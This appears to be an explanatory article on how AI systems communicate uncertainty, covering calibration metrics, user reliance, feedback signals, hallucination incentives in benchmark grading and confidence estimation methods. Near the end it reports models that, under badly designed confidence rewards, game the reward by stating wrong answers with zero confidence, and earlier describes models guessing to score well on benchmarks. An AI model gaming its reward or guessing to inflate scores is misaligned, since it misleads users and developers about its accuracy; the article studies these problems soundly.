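# How AI systems communicate uncertainty, and how user feedback is used to monitor them

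## The basic ideas: stated confidence, reliance and user feedback

An AI system communicates uncertainty by giving users some indication of how likely an answer is to be correct. A chatbot can do this in words ("I'm not sure, but"), with a percentage, by highlighting doubtful passages, by citing sources or by declining to answer. User feedback is information that goes from users to the developer. After releasing a system, the developer collects ratings and complaints and records what people do with the answers, partly to find out how well the system works. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and human-computer interaction study both, and much of their work is about whether people trust an answer more when it is more likely to be correct.

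### A medical question from end to end

A quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, according to Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of use with written scenarios for which doctors had already decided the right answers. They asked 1,298 people in the UK what care the patient in each scenario needed. Most participants consulted one of three chatbots. The experiment ran in late 2024, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Two participants typed in very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

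Nothing on the screen showed that the bad advice was bad. Lay users have no training in weighing one possible diagnosis against another, so they have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation, as *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, points out. They are left to judge the answer by how it sounds. One of Bean's participants justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

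The participant never saw the numbers that indicate whether the chatbot was confident. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can estimate the model's internal confidence from these probabilities, or by other methods such as asking the same question many times. Confidence here means the probability, internal or stated, that a system gives to its answer being correct.

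The confidence that an AI system shows users is distinct from its internal confidence score, and is usually a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the two on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities, the internal measure, matched the models' accuracy best, followed by verbal hedges and then by percentages that the models wrote out themselves.

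The reader then has to interpret the signal. When Terranova and her co-authors asked English speakers for the lowest and highest probability that a hedged answer conveyed, the ranges were about 23 percentage points wide on average. Readers also interpret numbers differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a displayed percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

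That remark concerns the most important decision, whether to check. Several interviewees wanted stated confidence to help them decide how much research to do themselves. In practice, people seem to check inconsistently. Yun and Bickmore's 2025 survey, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, found only 63 people who used chatbots for health information, of whom 12 had cross-checked it and 30 had followed the advice. A larger poll by the health research organisation KFF in March 2026, summarised in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, found that about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a health professional.

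The last step is feedback to the developer. If the person in the dark room gets worse, the developer finds out only if someone reports it or the conversation shows signs of trouble.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence signal has two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

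Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. System A states 70% confidence in every answer. System B states 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 54 are correct, and 40% in the other 40, of which 16 are correct. Both systems are perfectly calibrated. But a reader with time to check 40 of System B's answers can check the ones marked 40% and will find 24 of the 30 errors. With System A, the reader has to choose at random and will find about 12.

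The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $K$ bins by confidence and take the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size $n_k$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(k)-\text{conf}(k)\bigr|$$

For A there is one bin, and the gap is $|0.70-0.70|=0$. For B there are two:

$$0.6\times|0.90-0.90|+0.4\times|0.40-0.40|=0$$

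So ECE cannot tell the systems apart. The Brier score can. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the result $z_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The two systems score

$$\text{A: }\frac{70(0.3)^2+30(0.7)^2}{100}=0.21$$

$$\text{B: }\frac{54(0.1)^2+6(0.9)^2+16(0.6)^2+24(0.4)^2}{100}=0.15$$

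The difference of 0.06 is in resolution, which measures how far accuracy within the bins departs from overall accuracy. Resolution is $0.6(0.9-0.7)^2+0.4(0.4-0.7)^2=0.06$ for B and zero for A.

A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. System A scores 0.5, the level of chance, and System B scores about 0.79. AUROC depends only on how the confidence figures rank. If B displayed 95% and 45% instead, its AUROC would stay at 0.79 even though every figure was five points too high, which is why *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) regards AUROC on its own as less useful for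 deployment.

System A is hypothetical, but real systems resemble it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, confidence read from its internal state, and confidence inferred from its behaviour. All three had an ECE of about 0.04, with no reliable difference between them, though they were measured on different sets of questions. But the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of the stated one.

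Training can also push a model towards A, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a model with a reward that included the Brier score, which ought to favour B. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. Their explanation is that the model started out producing almost only high confidence values, and this kind of training only reinforces or discourages values the model produces.

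The Brier score needs careful interpretation too, because it depends partly on accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models, and the best two scored 0.103, where lower is better. A system that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer would score 0.09, but its stated confidence would not help users decide which answers to check.

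These measures can show how much information about a model's confidence is lost before it reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' internal confidence with people's estimates of how likely each answer was to be correct. The people saw only the models' written explanations. The models' confidence had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence, a difference the paper calls the calibration gap.

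### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

A confidence of 40% can have different causes. The model may lack the relevant knowledge, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty; more or better information reduces it. Or the outcome itself may be unpredictable, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no extra training data would improve on a prediction of 50% heads. Researchers usually classify the uncertainty from ambiguous questions as aleatoric too. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model can have the knowledge needed to answer a question and still produce several valid responses because the question allows more than one.

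Both problems can affect the question "What is causing my headache?" If the message leaves out how suddenly the pain began, the description may fit either a migraine or a haemorrhage, and even a model with complete medical knowledge would have to assign some probability to each. Users often leave out information like this. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their transcripts closely, and in 16 the opening message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later.

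The useful response depends on why the system is uncertain. If it lacks knowledge, the user needs a source or a doctor. If the question is incomplete, the system should ask for the missing details. If the outcome is a matter of chance, the probability is the best answer available. The user can't tell from "40%" alone which of these applies.

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges, however, that nobody can fully separate these causes. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the two-way split is too crude for language models, where the prompt adds variation of its own. The headache example suggests another reason to doubt the split. Textbooks define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, but the patient can remove this ambiguity by adding one sentence, so what counts as irreducible depends on whether the question is allowed to change.

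### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's answer or agreeing with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they distrust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people also rely on systems to save time or effort. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect answers, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones.

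A warning under every answer might well lower trust. Whether that is an improvement depends on which answers people stop believing. Take a reader who cannot check anything and must simply accept or reject each of System B's 100 answers (the figures for partial rejection are averages):

| What the reader does | Incorrect answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
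| Accepts everything | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Rejects 20 answers at random | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Rejects 20 of the answers marked 40% | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Rejects all 40 answers marked 40% | 6 | 16 | 22 |

Rejecting 20 answers at random reduces over-reliance, so it would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance, but it leaves the reader worse off than believing everything. Rejecting 20 answers from the doubtful group does help. These totals treat accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. A similar problem has occurred with real displays. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct responses.

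A questionnaire about trust would not distinguish these readers. Counting how often people accept advice can also mislead, because someone who was already going to call an ambulance has not relied on a chatbot that recommends one. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants make a decision, see the AI's advice, and then revise their decision if they wished. Researchers can then count how often participants switched from a wrong answer to follow correct advice, and how often they kept a right answer despite incorrect advice.

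### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement by a user, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a written report. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from the user's behaviour. *Feedback by Design* (2026) gives clicks, skips and time spent as examples. In conversations, the richest source is the user's next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts these messages into praise, rephrased requests, complaints that the answer was wrong (with or without a correction) and requests for clarification. A typed correction is deliberate, but it is still implicit feedback because the user addresses it to the chatbot to get a better answer, and the developer has to find and interpret it.

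Explicit judgements are easier to interpret than signals in users' follow-up messages, but much rarer. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chatbot for software developers, users pressed a thumb button on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. About 67% of conversations contained a follow-up message that software could analyse for signs of satisfaction. Users may rarely rate responses partly because they get nothing out of it. In usability tests with eBay users and staff, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that feedback features often did not clearly explain how the user would benefit.

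Neither form of feedback is ground truth, meaning the correct answer or actual outcome against which to judge the advice. The person told to lie down may have found the reply clear and kind, and pressed thumbs-up. In Pew Research Center's survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful. In Bean's experiment, participants with chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than those who used their ordinary sources. The two studies involved different people and models, so their findings do not contradict each other, but the helpfulness ratings cannot show whether the information was accurate. The worst errors may be the least visible. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) suggests that dangerous answers are under-reported because hardly anyone will search a patient's chat history after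 a catastrophe.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish when a stated probability would help a reader who uses it sensibly, but not whether readers use it that way. Tests on models compare confidence with ground truth over thousands of questions, but they involve no readers. Involving people can change the results greatly. Bean and colleagues found that models alone named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Simulated patients were not a good substitute for real people, because their scores for naming conditions bore no relationship to the real scores.

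Experiments on people can show that a particular display changed their beliefs or reliance, because who sees it is decided at random. But participants usually have little at stake. In Bean's study, for example, none of them actually had the headache. Surveys and interviews reach people with real problems, but record what they say they do, which may differ from what they do.

Measuring a deployed system means checking samples of its real output, which works only where someone can establish the correct answer. Conversation logs cover far more behaviour, but mostly lack correct answers. In a live experiment called an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. The result can show that a change made people return or press thumbs-up more often, but neither necessarily means that the answers were better. Case reports usually describe single failures in more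 detail than the other methods do, but they don't show how common such failures are.

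## Theory: when a stated probability helps the person who reads it

### When an answer is worth checking

A reader who can check an answer has to decide whether the check is worth the trouble. Let $c$ be the probability that the answer is correct, $k$ the cost of a check and $L$ the cost of an error that nobody catches. Accepting the answer unchecked costs $(1-c)L$ on average. Checking costs $k$, provided that the check always finds an error and that correcting it is free. So the reader should check when

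$$(1-c)\,L>k,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad c<1-\frac{k}{L}.$$

Suppose checking an answer carries a loss of 1 and an uncaught error carries a loss of 5. The reader should then check every answer with confidence below 80%. System A states 70% for all 100 of its answers, so its reader should check them all, for a total loss of 100. Accepting them all would let through 30 errors, for a loss of 150. System B's reader can accept the 60 answers marked 90%, six of which are wrong, and check the 40 marked 40%, for a total loss of $6\times5+40\times1=70$.

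Both systems are perfectly calibrated, so the saving of 30 comes entirely from System B's better discrimination. The size of the saving also depends on how much an error costs. If an error cost 20, even the answers marked 90% would be worth checking, and both readers would pay 100. If an error cost 1.5, no answer would be worth checking, and both would pay 45. System B's signal saves money only when an error costs between about 1.7 and 10 times as much as a check, because outside that range the reader would treat every answer the same way.

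Calibration matters because the reader compares the stated figure with a threshold. If System B displayed 97% and 85% instead of 90% and 40%, its AUROC would not change, but a reader who took the figures at face value would accept every answer, for a total loss of 150. A reader who ignored the figures and knew only that 30% of the answers were wrong would check every answer, for a total loss of 100.

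The rule assumes that the reader knows both costs, that every error is equally harmful and that the reader has no other evidence about the answer. It also assumes that a check always finds the error, which is the most doubtful assumption. Someone with no medical training who looks up a chatbot's diagnosis, for example, may well miss a mistake in it. If a check finds only half of the errors, checking one of System A's answers prevents an average loss of $0.3\times5\times0.5=0.75$. This is less than the check costs, so the reader should stop checking and accept the total of 150. System B's doubtful answers are still worth checking, but 12 of their 24 errors now go undetected and the total rises from 70 to 130.

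### When readers have evidence of their own

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) points out that anyone who decides from an AI's calibrated confidence alone does best with a threshold rule, acting only when the confidence is high enough. But people often know things that the AI does not, as when a doctor can examine the patient. The paper shows that calibration may then not be enough for them to make the best decisions.

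In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's model, a person first forms their own confidence that something is true, such as that a patient has a disease, then sees the AI's confidence and decides whether to act. The researchers assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when either confidence rises, and they call a policy with this property monotone. They prove that in some cases every monotone policy is worse than the best possible one, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is also a sound guide.

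In a hypothetical example, a doctor sees 180 patients, and an AI estimates each patient's chance of having a disease as either 40% or 60%.

| | AI confidence 40% | AI confidence 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own confidence low | 18 of 45 are ill (40%) | 6 of 30 are ill (20%) |
| Doctor's own confidence high | 18 of 45 are ill (40%) | 48 of 60 are ill (80%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 36 of the 90 patients at 40% are ill and 54 of the 90 at 60%. The doctor's judgement is also informative, as 32% of the patients in the top row are ill, compared with 63% in the bottom row. Suppose a test costs 3 and a missed illness costs 10, so that a test is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 30%. The best policy is to test everyone except the 30 patients in the top right cell, at a total cost of 510. Under this policy, a doctor who doubts the diagnosis should test when the AI's confidence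 is 40% but not when it is 60%, a rule that hardly anyone would discover. The best monotone policy is to test everybody, which costs 540.

This could happen if the AI gave a probability of 60% because of an abnormal blood result, while the doctor could see a recent injury that explained the result. The figure would be right on average but much too high for the patients whose diagnosis the doctor doubts. A better AI does not necessarily solve the problem, because the doctor can observe things the AI cannot. The proof covers even an AI that gives the true probability based on everything it can observe.

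What repairs it is a relation between the two confidences that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human-alignment. Write $b$ for the AI's confidence, $h$ for the person's and $Y=1$ for the event that the patient is ill. Perfect alignment requires that

$$P(Y=1\mid b,h)\le P(Y=1\mid b',h')\quad\text{whenever } b\le b'\text{ and }h\le h'.$$

The condition requires that illness never become less likely when one confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. The top row of the table violates it. Some monotone policy is optimal when the condition holds exactly, and close to optimal when the violations are small.

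Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would display 20% for the patients in the top right cell and 80% for those below them, so the doctor could test everyone above 30%. However, the system needs the doctor's own confidence level before it displays a figure, and AI advisers do not usually work this way.

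The 2023 paper looked for this effect in existing data from 471 people who had an AI's help in judging paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and strangers' incomes. People with the AI did better than the AI alone only in the cities task, where alignment was closest. This is weak evidence because the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the paper states that its conclusions should be treated with caution.

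Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, followed it with an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. The experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards each group saw. When participants first guessed the less common colour in the pile, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the more common one more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

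However, these groups differed in the cards they saw as well as in alignment. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because it saw the same kinds of hands as the worst-aligned group, but with the AI's figures recalibrated to fit people's own confidence. It chose the right colour only about two percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. Recalibration had removed less than half of the worst misalignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from a more thorough correction.

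Alignment may also make a good policy easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves this for perfect alignment. Using data from two studies of people, it also finds that the advantage can persist despite some violations of alignment. However, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) proposes that people's confidence in themselves may drift towards the AI's. If it does, a system calibrated to how confident doctors were before they used it could gradually become misaligned.

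### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In the cases so far, the AI has always reported its confidence honestly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines why language models so often state guesses as fact. The paper, written mostly by OpenAI staff, uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model whose probabilities fit the text well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the documents contain no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

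Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $c$ of being right earns $c$ points on average, and abstaining earns nothing, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than abstaining. The paper examined ten influential benchmarks, of which nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

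The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

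The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and an error costs $\frac{t}{1-t}$, where $t$ is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. The average score for answering is

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $c>t$. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 90% requires 9.

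This is the checking rule in another form. For a reader who accepts every answer the system gives and looks up whatever it declines to answer, a lookup counts as a loss of 1 and an incorrect answer as a loss of 5. Compared with abstention, a correct answer therefore leaves the reader 1 better off, and an incorrect one leaves the reader 4 worse off. A penalty of 4 corresponds to a threshold of 80%, the same as before. Under this scoring, System B would score $54-6\times4=30$ by giving only the answers it marks 90%, and $70-30\times4=-50$ by answering everything.

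Penalizing errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt this practice because specialist tests of hallucination get little attention. Without a stated penalty, a model that answers freely will do best under lenient scoring and a cautious one will do best under strict scoring. Stating the penalty allows one model to do well under both by changing how often it abstains.

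The 2026 paper tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple precaution, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% in Gemini's case. With the rule stated, it raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain there did not come from abstention. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

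### Objections and adoption

The mathematics shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of the guessing in real products comes from benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that better benchmarks would mainly change which models developers release. They would change training directly only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing objects on commercial grounds that users want a confident answer to every question, and that working out whether an answer is reliable takes extra computation. The precaution tested by Kalai and colleagues supports his point about computation, since it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. Human raters who prefer confident answers may add to the pressure on models to answer confidently. OpenAI's *Why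 language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, responds to the related claim that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that models can abstain. This shows that a cautious chatbot is possible but doesn't show that people would use it. Stating the threshold helps somewhat, because a user who wants a best guess can ask for one. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a threshold, so the developer still has to choose a default.

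Models may also fail to follow the threshold. The four models in the 2026 experiment abstained more often as the threshold rose, but their negative scores show that they still answered too often. Training on the rule may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train a single model on many thresholds, after which it hallucinated at nearly the same rate at every threshold.

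The scoring also recognises only correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, so it gives no credit for a useful hedge. Abstention imposes one threshold on everybody, whereas a stated probability lets each reader apply their own. Someone choosing a quiz answer could use a suggestion marked 40%, while someone choosing a dose of medicine could reject it. Kalai and colleagues answer that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from people "who disregard low-confidence warnings". They add that a model could be wrong every time and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence in each answer.

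Some benchmarks had begun to penalise errors by 2026. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, so answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a 4-point penalty per error to test products that search a set of documents before answering. The products are not told the scoring rule, because the test is meant to measure how often they abstain in ordinary use.

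The benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) also penalises errors, and only three leading models scored above zero when it appeared. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave wrong answers to about 49 of every 100 questions, or 81% of those it did not get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an updated version now makes up 15% of the company's general index of model performance, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination.

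That weighting often does not favour guessing, though it may still appear to. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as errors divided by all responses that are not correct, including abstentions. For a model with 50 correct answers, 25 errors and 25 abstentions, replacing an abstention with a guess would raise the combined score, on average, only if the guess had more than about a two-thirds chance of being right. This threshold depends on the model's other results, so the examiner could not follow Kalai and colleagues' recommendation to state it in the question.

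All the cost calculations assume that a reader takes 40% confidence to mean a 60% chance of error, and acts accordingly. Someone who accepts System B's doubtful answers anyway incurs a cost of 150, the same as if the system had displayed no confidence level. In the 2023 data on paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes, people's confidence rose with the AI's, as it should. Only experiments can show whether it rises by the right amount, and whether a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" has the same effect as a number.

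## Tests on models: how well stated confidence matches accuracy

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents cover uncertainty. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty, which includes being truthful about uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also dropped most of the rules on style. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

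In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The model should mention its uncertainty whenever this would, or should, change what the user does. It should normally use everyday phrases such as "I think", and give percentages only on request.

One example in OpenAI's Model Spec uses MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model that knows it should give it, and adding "if I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault. If asked for the hash of "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them similar overall.

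The 2025 ranking orders the outcomes but doesn't give them values, and the right behaviour depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a plain correct answer is worth 1, a hedged correct answer 0.8, declining to answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a plain wrong answer −3. With confidence $c$, a plain answer is worth $c-3(1-c)$ on average and a hedged one $0.8c-(1-c)$. The model should then answer plainly above about 91% confidence, hedge between 56% and 91%, and decline to answer below 56%. If errors did twice as much harm, the two thresholds would rise to about 95% and 71%. So even a model that expresses its confidence to users only in words needs something like a numerical estimate to choose between these responses.

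In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model for "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official body. The model should also avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. Some tact is allowed. For example, someone facing a difficult diagnosis may not want to hear the odds that a treatment will work, so the model may first need to find out whether they do.

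These norms require a model's confidence to match its accuracy and its wording to match its confidence. Researchers have to test these two requirements separately. OpenAI's own compliance tests, presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), cover the whole Model Spec, including style and conflicting instructions, so a good overall result would not show that a model meets either requirement.

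### Ways of estimating confidence

The cheapest estimate comes from the token probabilities that a model calculates anyway. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used them to give each word of an answer an uncertainty score. A long word may consist of several tokens, so they averaged the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities and converted the result back. If the three parts of "uncertainty" had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, the word would score

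$$1-(0.9\times0.6\times0.95)^{1/3}\approx0.20.$$

Averaging keeps long words from getting lower confidence scores just because they have more parts. The method needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide. It also measures the model's confidence in a wording, which may differ from its confidence in the fact. For example, if a model is certain of a diagnosis but equally likely to write "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction", each phrase gets about half the probability.

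In a second method, the model judges its own answer. The researcher puts the question and the model's answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) popularised this method. Because the model is judging the answer's content, it matters less that the same answer could have been worded differently. The method takes one more short request. However, the gap in knowledge that caused a wrong answer can also lead the model to judge that answer true.

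Asking for a percentage is simpler still and works with any chatbot, but the percentage is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper arguing for a different kind of model, contends that language models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. That is too strong as a general rule, since some models' percentages are informative, but it explains why the percentages need testing before anyone relies on them.

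Researchers can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Answers may agree in meaning but differ in wording, so a method called semantic entropy groups them by meaning first. Suppose a model names the likeliest cause of a patient's anaemia ten times:

| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of vitamin B12 | "vitamin B12" (3), "cobalamin" (2), "B12" (1) | 60% |
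| Lack of folate | "folate" (2), "vitamin B9" (1) | 30% |
| Lack of iron | "iron" (1) | 10% |

Another model, or the same one, does the grouping by checking whether each answer implies the other. Entropy then measures how spread out the groups are:

$$H=-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.90$$

The entropy of the ten answers would be 0 if they all meant the same and about 2.30 if they all differed in meaning. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give about 1.70, nearly twice the true spread, and the most common answer would appear to have only 30% support.

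This method needs no access to the model's internals, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more. It also cannot detect consistent errors. If all ten answers named B12 deficiency but the patient lacked iron, the entropy would be zero. A high value doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge or the question lacks detail. Entropy is also not a probability. The 60% share could serve as a confidence figure, but only after someone had tested it against known correct answers.

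Researchers can instead estimate whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. They run the model on thousands of questions with known answers, record the activations, and train a small program called a probe to predict from them which answers are right. Once trained, the probe takes very little computation to run. However, building one requires access to the activations, and the patterns it learns may be specific to the questions it was trained on.

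The last method, conformal prediction, turns any of these estimates into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency. To get 90% coverage, a researcher takes, for example, 99 questions with known answers and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The researcher sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, because $0.9\times(99+1)=90$. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

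For a new patient, the model may give B12 deficiency 92%, and the set contains one diagnosis. For another it may give B12 45%, folate 30%, iron 20% and kidney disease 5%, and the set contains the first three. The size of the set signals the uncertainty. (Whether people decide better with such sets is a matter for experiments on displays.)

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets. But it is an average over questions, so a system with 95% coverage on easy questions and 70% on hard ones still reaches 90% overall if a fifth of the questions are hard. It also assumes that new questions resemble the 99 used to set the threshold, which may not be true once real users arrive. With free text, nobody can list every possible answer, so the system usually has to sample some, and the correct one may not be among them.

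### Training models to state better confidence

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, a form of reinforcement learning in which an error and an abstention both earn nothing. The theory of grading predicts that this will encourage guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a remedy. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus the squared difference between $q$ and the result. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

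$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr],$$

which is highest when $q=p$. An honest model therefore earns $p^2$ on average. With a 40% chance of being right it earns 0.16 by saying so and loses 0.2 by claiming certainty, whereas the ordinary reward pays 0.4 in both cases. And since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best to give the answer most likely to be correct.

The second property is easy to lose. Suppose the penalty is the logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest probabilities. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving that answer and honestly stating 50% confidence would earn $0.5+\ln0.5\approx-0.19$ on average. The model could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The wrong answer earns more whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, so this reward would damage accuracy only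 on harder questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) observed this pattern in practice. With badly designed rewards, models exploited the confidence term selectively and lost accuracy, compared with training for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions.

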